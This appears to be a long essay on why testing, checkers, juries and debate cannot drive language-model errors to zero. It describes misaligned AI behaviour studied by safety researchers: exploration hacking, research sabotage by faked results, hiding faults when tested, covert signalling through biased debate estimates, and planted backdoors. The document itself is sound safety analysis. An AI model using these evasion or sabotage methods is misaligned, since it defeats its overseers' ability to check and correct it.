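Aircraft control software shows how far testing can fall short. Typically, it must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that one copy of a system that just meets this requirement would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be about 114 years.

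Butler and Finelli then asked whether fixing bugs during testing would help. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.26% after the third and 0.077% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

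Most uses of a language model don't need anything like this reliability. A developer can also test many copies of a model at once, and faster than people would use it, so billions of tests are conceivable. But models in use receive billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), so a fault that appears once in a billion answers could appear every day.

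### How many faults a model has

Bishop and Bloomfield's formula needs an estimate of N, the number of faults. Engineers can estimate this from the number of lines in a program, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate the number of faults in a language model. A model can receive only finitely many questions of a given length, so the number of wrong answers is finite. But that number may be so large that its being finite makes no practical difference.

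Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, where testing and correction leave the failure rate unchanged. A language model could come close to this. Its 1% error rate could come from ten billion unrelated faults, each affecting one answer in a trillion. A million tests would reveal about 10,000 errors, but if each patch corrected only one fault, patching them all would lower the error rate only from 1% to 0.999999%.

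Patching works much better than this if many errors share a cause and training on one of them corrects the others too.

At the other extreme, there may be good reason to think that a program has no faults. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, an extension of Bishop and Bloomfield's theory, finds that such a program can have a high probability of running for any length of time without failing. This confidence comes mostly from whatever made a fault unlikely, such as a very simple design, and there is no similar reason to think that a language model has no faults.

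### Patches that fail or do damage

The formula also assumes that the developer removes a fault as soon as it causes a failure. If each fault has to cause d failures before a repair works, the limit is d times as high. Ten failures per fault would raise the earlier limit from 370 wrong answers in a million to 3,700. Some patches may make a fault rarer without removing it, as even the best patches did in the study of Claude as a safety researcher.

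Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a patch that adds a new fault does little harm in the long run, because further testing exposes the new fault too. Their argument holds if such patches are uncommon. If one patch in five adds a fault, a developer who starts with 1,000 faults has to fix about 1,250 in total. But if each patch adds one fault on average, the developer has as many faults after a thousand patches as at the start.

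Littlewood and Strigini worry more about new faults, because there is no limit to how much a single bad fix can increase the failure rate. They think the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

This problem is worse for a language model. Bishop and Bloomfield assume that removing one fault does not affect how often the others cause failures. That is plausible when a programmer corrects one line, but further training changes numbers inside the model that affect its answers to many other questions. Strictly speaking, the result is a new model, and tests of the old one do not show how often it fails.

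### What a clean test shows

Suppose the developer makes a last patch, tests the new version on n questions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n, meaning that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

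If a model makes no errors in a million tests, the upper bound on its error rate is about three in a million. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes about three billion tests without an error, and every answer has to be scored correctly. If the scorer overlooks a certain kind of error, that error won't show up in the results, however often the model makes it.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests of language models. The work is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and goes back to 1983. For a harm that occurs in 1% of answers, Kaur finds that 298 prompts are enough to reduce the chance of a clean result to about 5%. The same tests reveal much less about rarer harms:

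| Prompts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 298 | 1% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5% |

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. At this level of confidence, both are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% but too small to rule out 0.1%.

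Kaur also asks how strongly a clean test result should persuade a developer that a new model is safer than an old one. Suppose the old model causes harm once in 72,000 prompts and the new one may do so half as often. On 100,000 prompts, a model with the old rate has a 25% chance of causing no harm, and a model with the lower rate has a 50% chance. A clean result therefore only doubles the odds that the rate has halved. If the harm is rarer, the same 100,000 prompts change the odds by less than a factor of two. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size cannot certify safety for such harms.

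This conclusion depends on the standard Kaur chose. The 100,000 clean tests still put an upper bound of about three in 100,000 on the harm rate. That may be good enough for many uses, but not for a model that answers billions of questions when a single failure would be catastrophic.

The calculations also assume that the prompts are independent, although testers often write many versions of the same prompt. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a slight correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts. The upper limit on the failure rate would then rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur calls this correction an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a test with no failures weaker evidence.

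If testers can reproduce even one failure, they know that the model is capable of it, whereas a clean result may only mean that nobody asked the right question.

### Searches that adapt

Red teamers usually choose each question based on the last answer, so their questions are not independent trials. Kaur counts 100 questions asked this way by one expert as a single trial. On that count, thirty such attempts without a failure are 30 clean trials, not 3,000, and the 3/n rule does not apply to the individual questions.

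But one attempt by a skilled red team can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. How much it provides depends on how often the team would report a failure in a model that has the fault, and how often it would report one in an acceptable model. In Kaur's invented example, these probabilities are 90% and 10%. If this team reports no failure, that result is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a faulty one. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely should now be 90% confident that the model is acceptable. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

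A high success rate alone does not make a red team informative. If a team reported a failure in 90% of unacceptable models and 90% of acceptable ones, finding nothing would be equally likely for both, so it would not help determine whether a model is acceptable.

A developer has to test a red team on a model with a known fault to learn how often the team finds one. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the team's success rate. The rate may also be misleading, because the model being checked might recognise the test and hide a fault that the model with the known fault showed openly.

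Adaptive search makes it easier to find faults, and a failed search can be strong evidence that a particular fault is absent. But the evidence covers only faults like those the team has shown it can find, so it doesn't put an upper limit on the model's error rate across all questions.

### Questions that testers do not ask

The 3/n rule and the reliability-growth formula both assume that each kind of question is as common in testing as in use. If one in a million test questions is about leap years, a model that gets every such question wrong has a 37% chance of answering a million test questions without an error. But if one in ten of the questions that users ask on 29 February is about leap years, a tenth of that day's answers will be wrong.

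Kaur states that a clean test result places no limit on failures in actual use without some assumption linking the tests to that use. To see how closely the two match, Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark against 9,089 real questions to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. However, the real questions came from ordinary users, while the benchmarks imitate attackers, and Kaur had no real questions from attackers.

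People also change how they use a program. Bishop and Bloomfield treat each new way of using it almost as a new program, whose testing starts from zero. In the failure records of one telephone exchange, reliability sometimes fell below the predicted minimum after long use, apparently because companies were installing the exchange at new sites with different settings. Users keep finding new uses for a language model, so part of its work is always fairly untested.

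The growth formula does not apply to red teaming, because a red team deliberately departs from ordinary use and may never find faults that it doesn't think to look for.

### Twenty rounds of searching and retraining

These premises can be compared with the results of *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), which repeated the cycle for 20 rounds on a model that is now very old. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph of text. To make rapid progress possible, the study used only ten paragraphs, from works of science, history, biography and fiction.

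In each round, paid workers wrote 550 statements and earned a bonus for each one that fooled the model. Other workers checked the labels. The researchers then trained the model on everything collected so far, and workers tried to fool the new version in the next round. For comparison, a second group always tried to fool the original model, and a third wrote statements without seeing any model.

During the first four rounds, training on statements written without a model gave the most accurate results. After 20 rounds the order had reversed, and the model that workers tried to fool in every round made 26% fewer errors on a separate test than the one trained on those statements. As the model improved, the workers wrote more varied and complex statements, and fooled it less and less often.

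Progress was levelling off when Wallace and colleagues stopped. After training on roughly 700 examples for each paragraph, the best model got 84.4% of statements right, while people averaged 93.2%. A newer model trained on the same data reached only 85.8%.

The model also improved only on the ten paragraphs. On two tests with other texts, it did about as well as it had before the 20 rounds, and about as well as the models trained on the other workers' statements. A current model would do far better on this task, so the scores matter little now. But the experiment shows that a falling success rate for the testers is poor evidence that a model has few faults left, because the workers were finding fewer errors while the model still made many on the separate test.

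### Forecasting failures that tests did not produce

A developer who can't find the remaining faults may still be able to estimate how often they will cause failures. Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. A model may refuse a harmful request in a test and still have a one in 10,000 chance of complying. A test that records only the refusal doesn't show how this chance differs between requests.

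Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the probability of a bad answer to each question in a small sample, even if no bad answer occurs.
2. Take the ten questions with the highest probabilities.
3. Measure how the highest probability grows with the number of questions, and extend the trend to the number expected in use.

The trend follows a power law in the logarithm of the probability. An invented example shows what this means. If the highest probability is one in 10⁶ among 100 questions and one in 10⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast assumes that it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase:

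| Number of questions | Highest probability of a bad answer to any of them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But in use, someone would eventually ask a question that produces a bad answer one time in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

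A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be precise enough for a developer who only needs to know whether to expect one failure a year or a thousand a day. The forecasts assume that the questions asked in use come from the same source as those in the sample and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when either assumption fails. They also point out that a deliberate search for the worst question may find failures too rare to matter in use, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

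### Faults that no efficient test can find

Some faults can escape every practical search. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can plant a hidden fault, or backdoor, in a model that sorts inputs into categories. The developer can then slightly change almost any input so that the model puts it in the wrong category. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, anyone else querying the model would need an impossible amount of computing time to find even one input that reveals the backdoor. For some simple kinds of model, examining the inner workings does not help either.

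The proof rules out a general guarantee that a thorough enough search will find every fault in a reasonable time. It concerns deliberately planted backdoors, so it does not show that ordinary errors are equally well hidden. Random tests would practically never trigger such a backdoor, so it adds almost nothing to the average error rate, but the person who planted it can trigger it at will.

Goldwasser and other colleagues later showed that a user can neutralise some backdoors without detecting them. The user works out the answer to a question from the model's replies to other, randomly chosen questions, rather than relying on its direct answer. For example, suppose a program should multiply a number by 3, divide by 101 and return the remainder, but someone has made it give a wrong result for the number 5 and no other. To find the result for 5, the user picks a random number from 0 to 100,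 say 20, and asks about 25 and 20. The program correctly returns 75 and 60, and the difference is 15, the right answer for 5. The fault can affect the result only if the random number is 0 or 5, which has a probability of 2 in 101.

Kompella and Adleman's checker for modular exponentiation uses a similar trick. In both cases, a known mathematical rule connects the answer the user wants to the answers to random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their results for tasks with this kind of structure, such as those described by a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody knows a comparable rule for an ordinary question in English, such as whether a contract allows a tenant to keep a dog.

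## Whether checking every answer can reach zero error

A checker examines each answer as it arrives, so it can catch an error that no tester foresaw. Where an exact check exists, as for greatest common divisors, it rejects every wrong answer. Repeating a random check such as Freivalds' test makes the chance of accepting a wrong answer as small as the user likes. But most questions people ask language models have only fallible checkers, and how far these checkers can reduce errors depends on whether they repeat the same mistakes.

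In the example of a million answers, three checks that err independently reduce 10,000 wrong answers to 10, but also reject 14% of the right ones. Suppose instead that 500 of the wrong answers repeat a popular misconception that the checker shares. Each check still catches 90% of the other wrong answers that reach it, but these 500 pass all three checks.

| Checks | Wrong answers left, independent mistakes | Wrong answers left, shared blind spot | Right answers discarded | Error rate among delivered answers, shared blind spot |
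|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,450 | 49,500 | 0.154% |
| 2 | 100 | 595 | 96,500 | 0.067% |
| 3 | 10 | 510 | 141,000 | 0.060% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 500 | 224,000 | 0.065% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 500 | 397,000 | 0.084% |

No number of checks brings the total below 500. Checks after the third make the delivered answers slightly less reliable, because they remove thousands of right answers and almost no wrong ones.

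### Juries that share mistakes

Using several models as checkers can add little accuracy, because the models may share blind spots. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models that judge whether an answer is correct, and the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. If three judges of that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority verdict would be right about 97% of the time, but the best of the ten three-judge panels tested reached only 89.61%.

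The benefit of a panel depends on the correlation c between its members' errors. With K judges, the variance of the share of wrong votes is proportional to [1 + (K − 1)c]/K. If c is 0, three judges reduce the variance to a third of a single judge's. If c is 0.5, they reduce it only to two thirds, and no number of judges can reduce it below half.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests this on juries in which one model votes several times. On one benchmark, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for predictions that accounted for the correlation between votes.

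Judges may also share the mistakes they are most sure of. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines a specialised judging model called Jev. In 82 of 83 cases where Jev was confidently wrong, a panel of three higher-tier language models gave the same wrong answer. "Wrong" here means that the verdict differs from a reference label, so in some cases the label may be incorrect.

Juries drawn from different models do better in some respects. In the study by Carro and colleagues, seven jurors who were copies of one model tended to move towards wrong answers when they discussed a question. Outnumbered jurors with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered jurors with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. In mixed juries, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Ideally, a developer would choose jurors whose mistakes do not overlap, but *SLMJury* points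 out that this requires knowing which judge will be wrong on which question.

### Trying again until an answer passes

If the checkers reject an answer, the model can write another. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol have a model produce answers until enough checkers approve one. The checkers are copies of one model that vote separately.

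In one test, GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, was asked for the positive number p for which the two roots of x² + px + 12 = 0 differ by exactly 1. The model nearly always found the correct answer, 7, but when the user insisted that the answer was 5, its final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 attempts. Each checker approved about 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. When six checkers reviewed each answer and at least four had to approve it, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong, and the cost was 6.6 times that of an unchecked answer. In a second test, the same rule reduced password leaks by a chatbot from about 22% of replies to 3.2%.

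Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checks grows. By their more cautious estimate, spending about 109 times the original cost would cut the failure rate on the mathematics question to one in a trillion. The proof requires that, of all the answers the model might give, the one checkers are most likely to approve is acceptable. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible answers is enormous.

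If the condition fails, more checking can make matters much worse. Suppose 99% of a model's drafts are right and each checker approves them 90% of the time, but the remaining 1% contain an attractive mistake that each checker approves 99% of the time. The model keeps writing drafts until every checker approves one:

| Checkers that must all approve | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|
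| None | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

Correct drafts rarely pass a hundred votes, but drafts with the attractive mistake often do. If that mistake appears in one draft in 1,000, a trial of 100 drafts has a 90% chance of not including it, so a developer could easily overlook it when choosing the number of checkers.

### Why a model that always answers must err

For some questions, a model can avoid errors only by declining to answer. Suppose users ask for the birthdays of 1,000 people whom the training data never mention. A model that always names a date will get about three right by luck and the rest wrong. Better reasoning cannot help, because the model has learned nothing from which it could infer the dates.

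*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) explains why models that never abstain must make errors of this kind, and argues that common tests encourage guessing. A test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention would give three points to the guessing model and none to a model that abstains. If the test instead deducts nine points for each wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 90% chance of being right.

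It is easy to see which answers to withhold in the birthday example, but much harder when the model and all its checkers share a misconception, because none of them is uncertain about the answer.

### A safety case built on debate

A developer who wants to rely on debate needs to know how many errors will remain and whether users can tolerate them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out what the developer would have to show. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

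Their example is a model that does AI research for the company that built it. Each task would take a person roughly 5 to 15 days. The model works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. To prevent this, the company trains the model through debate and continues this training during use.

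The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing strategy.
2. Debaters who play this way give wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit ε while the model is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Debaters may stop improving before they reach equilibrium. One possible cause is "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, a debater might always withhold a counterargument to keep people from learning it. Its rewards would level off just as if it had no better move. Buhl and colleagues suggest training one debater further while leaving the other unchanged. If the unchanged debater still wins about as often, that is evidence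 that it was not holding back. But they do not know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and call this a major gap.

Even at equilibrium, the answers may be wrong. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impractical procedure in which the debaters write out every possible argument and counterargument and judges rule on every branch. For debate to give correct answers, its results must nearly match those of this full procedure, and the full procedure must lead to the truth. Obfuscated arguments can prevent the results from matching. The full procedure may fail to reach the truth if an expert's knowledge comes from long experience and cannot be turned into explicit steps. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different branches, so that each judge sees a valid step in an invalid argument.

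Continued training is meant to stop new kinds of question from raising the error rate. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers retrain the model at regular intervals. But retraining corrects a model only after it has acted, so a model that behaved well in training in order to misbehave later could do damage before the next retraining.

The claim about harm depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage requires. Suppose the model takes 2,000 actions in a session and 0.1% of them are bad, or two on average. A plan that needs 20 bad actions is then very unlikely to succeed. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as it could. Their calculation still fails if the model can spread a plan over many sessions, if separate copies coordinate, or if the model becomes capable enough to need fewer actions.

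As a last safeguard, the company puts the finished paper through several debates and uses it only if the judge accepts it in all of them. This helps when the judge overlooks a flaw by chance. But if the flaw is of a kind the judge always misses, the paper will pass every debate, just as the 500 wrong answers pass every check.

### The errors that remain in the long run

Buhl and colleagues also express the expected harm as a limit on "regret", the total loss compared with a system that always acts as its developers intend. Over T decisions, the limit is

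O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

Here ρ is the greatest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and ε′ is the error rate that remains at equilibrium. The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor.

Dividing by T gives the loss per decision, ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows, but the second stays the same. Suppose a decision can cost at most $100, retraining takes place after every ten decisions, and 500 decisions in a million are wrong at equilibrium. With a constant factor of 1, the limits are:

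| Decisions | First term | Second term | Limit on loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10.00 | $0.05 | $10.05 |
| 1 million | $1.00 | $0.05 | $1.05 |
| 100 million | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.15 |
| 10 billion | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.06 |

The actual loss may be smaller, since many errors will cost less than $100. But the argument does not guarantee a loss below five cents per decision, however long the training continues. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit for testing and patching, N/(e·t), does tend to zero, but it depends on assumptions that language models may not satisfy.

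Whether such a floor is acceptable depends on how much harm one error can do. In a low-stakes setting, a few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm, and developers have time to notice and correct them. In a high-stakes setting, a single error may cause unacceptable harm. If one decision could cost $1 billion, the same error rate would put the floor at $500,000 per decision. Online training would not help, because the disaster could happen before the next update.

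Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their safety case to low-stakes settings, and concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not qualify. They suggest two ways to extend it. A developer could run debates on proposed actions before the model carries them out. Methods that expose exploration hacking might also help find situations in which a model would behave badly after training. They are far from confident in either. Even for low-stakes use, they write that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

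### Learning from an unreliable judge

The safety case assumes that a model can learn from debate verdicts even if the judge is sometimes wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how much damage wrong verdicts can do.

In Lechner and colleagues' model, yes-or-no questions arrive one at a time. For each question, one debater predicts the answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never learn the true answer. They do not know how the judge decides, but they know a set of possible judges that includes the real one. The researchers count the wrong predictions.

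If every verdict follows the judge's normal rule, the best strategy without random choices makes at most d mistakes, no matter how many questions arrive, where d depends on the set of possible judges. Lechner and colleagues study what happens when m verdicts are corrupted and may depart from the rule in any way. They prove that for some sets of judges, every strategy makes at least on the order of d·m mistakes. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16·d·m mistakes on average for any set.

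Ordinary online learning, in which the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction, is far less sensitive to corrupted answers. With m corrupted answers, a good method makes about m mistakes plus an amount that grows more slowly than m, so its error rate approaches the corruption rate. Suppose 1,000 of a million verdicts are corrupted and d is 20. An ordinary learner facing a problem of similar difficulty would be wrong about 0.12% of the time if the constant factors were 1. A learner that depends on debate verdicts could be wrong about 2% of the time.

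A small example from Lechner and colleagues shows how corruption can hide the truth. The correct answer is either yes to every question or no to every question. Each debater can make one of two arguments, so four exchanges are possible. Three lead to the right verdict and one to the wrong verdict, but the misleading exchange differs from question to question. Without corruption, the debaters can keep the average number of mistakes below nine.

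Suppose the verdict is wrong on a randomly chosen third of the questions, whatever the debaters argue, and right three quarters of the time on the rest. Overall, it is right exactly half the time, so it carries no more information than a coin toss. Over 3m questions, about m verdicts are corrupted and the debaters make about 1.5m mistakes.

These are worst-case results that assume exactly two possible answers, a finite list of arguments and a known set of possible judges. They do not describe how neural networks learn. The bounds for corrupted verdicts also assume that the debaters cooperate to find the truth, whereas debate normally rewards them for beating each other. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which, even with a reliable judge, competing debaters may be wrong on half of all questions, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake.

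Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random mistakes to average out during training. That is plausible when mistakes are rare and fall equally on both sides. In the example above, the corrupted questions are also chosen at random, but the corrupted verdicts always favour the wrong answer. The debaters cannot correct for this bias because they do not know about it.

### Mistakes the judge always makes

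Irving and colleagues recognised in their original proposal for debate that judges can make systematic errors. If one debater opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, the other may be unable to refute it, because the rebuttal might rest on facts that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to know which kinds of question people judge badly and avoid relying on debate for those.

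*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, considers a harder case, in which the judge is wrong on a small share ε of questions and nobody knows which. It proposes letting Bob overrule the judge on up to that share of questions. Alice then wins only if her argument holds under any set of errors of that size.

Suppose Alice claims that a drug is safe. If her argument depends on one judgment about one trial, Bob can win by reversing it. But he may be unable to reverse enough judgments if her argument uses thousands of varied ones and needs only most of them to be right. The rule reduces the risk from systematic judge error by rejecting answers that rest on too little evidence, including some correct ones.

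It is hard to decide which questions ε should be measured over. A judge might be right on 99% of the questions that people usually ask, but skilled debaters could steer every debate towards the other 1%. The judge would then be wrong every time, even though the assumption still held. Developers can instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, which can be recorded, but they still have to establish how many of the judgments are wrong.

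A commenter on the post objected that this is impossible when nobody knows the right answers. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could recheck some answers, which would give at least a rough estimate. The same commenter raised the opposite worry, that Bob might have too much power. The judgments relevant to a very specialised question may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule every one of them and Alice could never win.

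Several judges may help if their biases differ. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed how systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues also predicted that majority voting would preserve an error most jurors shared, and this happened in Carro and colleagues' juries of identical models. Those juries heard debates about statements chosen in advance, so the experiment does not show how a jury would fare against a debater trained to win, which could look for the claims on which the jury is most easily misled.

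Another possibility is to give more weight to confident judges, which UK AISI lists among its open research problems. This helps only if judges tend to be less sure when they are wrong. It worked best of the voting methods Carro and colleagues tried with people, but the panel of language models agreed with Jev on answers that Jev had got confidently wrong.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

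Even a judge who is always right may be manipulated in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is by choosing true evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict on the bridge but comes away with an unchecked impression of who is to blame.

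Holland and colleagues study this in doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice estimates a probability at each step and Bob may challenge it. Alice can convey a secret "yes" or "no" by making every estimate slightly too high for "yes" or slightly too low for "no". The rules have to tolerate small differences because honest estimates vary too. When the protocol's sensitivity constant K is 1, she can shift each estimate by almost 0.04 percentage points with hardly any effect on who wins.

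One such shift reveals practically nothing, but the information in the transcript grows with the number of steps multiplied by the square of the shift, up to the whole secret. With shifts of 0.04 percentage points, revealing the whole secret takes on the order of six million steps if the constant factors are 1. The leak is therefore tiny in short debates, though a less restrictive protocol would allow larger shifts.

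The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge Alice's average deviation over many steps as well as a single estimate. Honest errors tend to cancel out over many steps, so a steady push in one direction shows up in the average. In this example, a window of about 256 steps is enough to detect it. With this check, an honest Alice who defends a correct claim still wins at least 60% of debates, and an Alice who keeps pushing her estimates in one direction wins fewer than 1%. But an Alice who alternated high and low estimates in a prearranged pattern could keep her average deviation near zero. Holland and colleagues claim only that their check limits the strategy they studied.

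The soundness error does not measure this problem. A model could have a soundness error of zero and still influence its users in ways they did not ask for.

### The case for asymptotic guarantees

Buhl and colleagues call their approach an "asymptotic guarantee", an argument that if a model performs well enough in training, it must be approximately aligned with its developers' intentions. "Asymptotic" refers to what happens as training approaches its ideal result. Such a guarantee would give an upper limit on the error rate and state the assumptions behind it, but would not promise zero errors.

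They see an advantage in having a precise target. Provided that the reward is sound, whether a debater could have earned much more of it is a clearer question than whether a model is scheming, because scheming is hard to define. Researchers can also look for evidence on each assumption separately, for example by comparing human judgments with known answers in mathematics.

They also reply that low-stakes uses may matter a great deal. An AI company could use a carefully isolated model to work on safety methods for later, more dangerous systems. The model would only have to be right often enough that its remaining errors could not ruin the research.

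Buhl and colleagues propose combining debate with tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its inner workings, so that the whole case might hold even if each part has flaws. Irving, a co-author, has also launched an alignment research organisation, now called Resolution, that pursues several approaches to the safety of superintelligent AI.

As with checkers, the benefit of combining arguments depends on their independence. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if their flaws are unrelated, but could be as high as 10% if both rely on the same mistaken human judgments. A later paper that Buhl co-wrote, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warns that models with shared weights and training data may produce more correlated errors than human researchers do. According to its accompanying post, debate has no good way to combine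 correlated evidence.

### Red teaming the checker

A developer who cannot remove shared blind spots by adding checkers has to look for them by red teaming the checker. Testers look for wrong answers that the checker accepts, and perhaps for right ones that it rejects. The safety case for debate also relies on red teaming. Buhl and colleagues list ways in which the full procedure of arguments and judgments could go wrong, and they cite sufficient red teaming as the evidence that the list is complete.

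Reading accepted answers at random is a slow way to find errors. After three checks in the running example, about 849,000 answers remain and 510 of them are wrong, or one in 1,667. An expert would have to read about 5,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A tester who suspects that the checker shares popular misconceptions can instead write 100 answers based on those misconceptions and see at once how many the checker accepts.

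Testers can also plant flaws in good answers, so they know what the checker should find. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests judges this way. The median language model judge from 2026 changed its verdict in response to 93% of the flaws. Some of the other 7% may be noise, because a judge whose verdicts on the same answer vary will sometimes seem to miss a flaw by chance.

Other tests work without a known right answer. When a judge chooses the better of two answers, the order in which it reads them should not affect its verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges it examines, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. A developer can reduce this bias by randomising the order.

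Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before using debate on a new kind of question, developers check both the critic's advantage over the judge and whether the judge tests the critic's objections or simply accepts them.

A developer who finds a blind spot can patch the checker. If a new check catches 90% of the 500 shared errors, about 50 remain, and the total falls from 510 to 60. But the new check may reject more right answers, and the checker may have other blind spots that nobody has found. The limits on finding and patching faults in a model therefore also apply to its checker. The checker's faults are easier to find and patch than the model's when it has a narrow job, such as comparing dates with a contract, but hardly easier when it has to judge any answer to any question.

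The errors to look for also change as the model improves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training concentrates a model's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these may not resemble human mistakes. A checker that finds every flaw planted by people could still miss the flaws the model now produces. Testers therefore need to include errors from the current model, which they can identify only with a slower or more expert check than the one they are testing.
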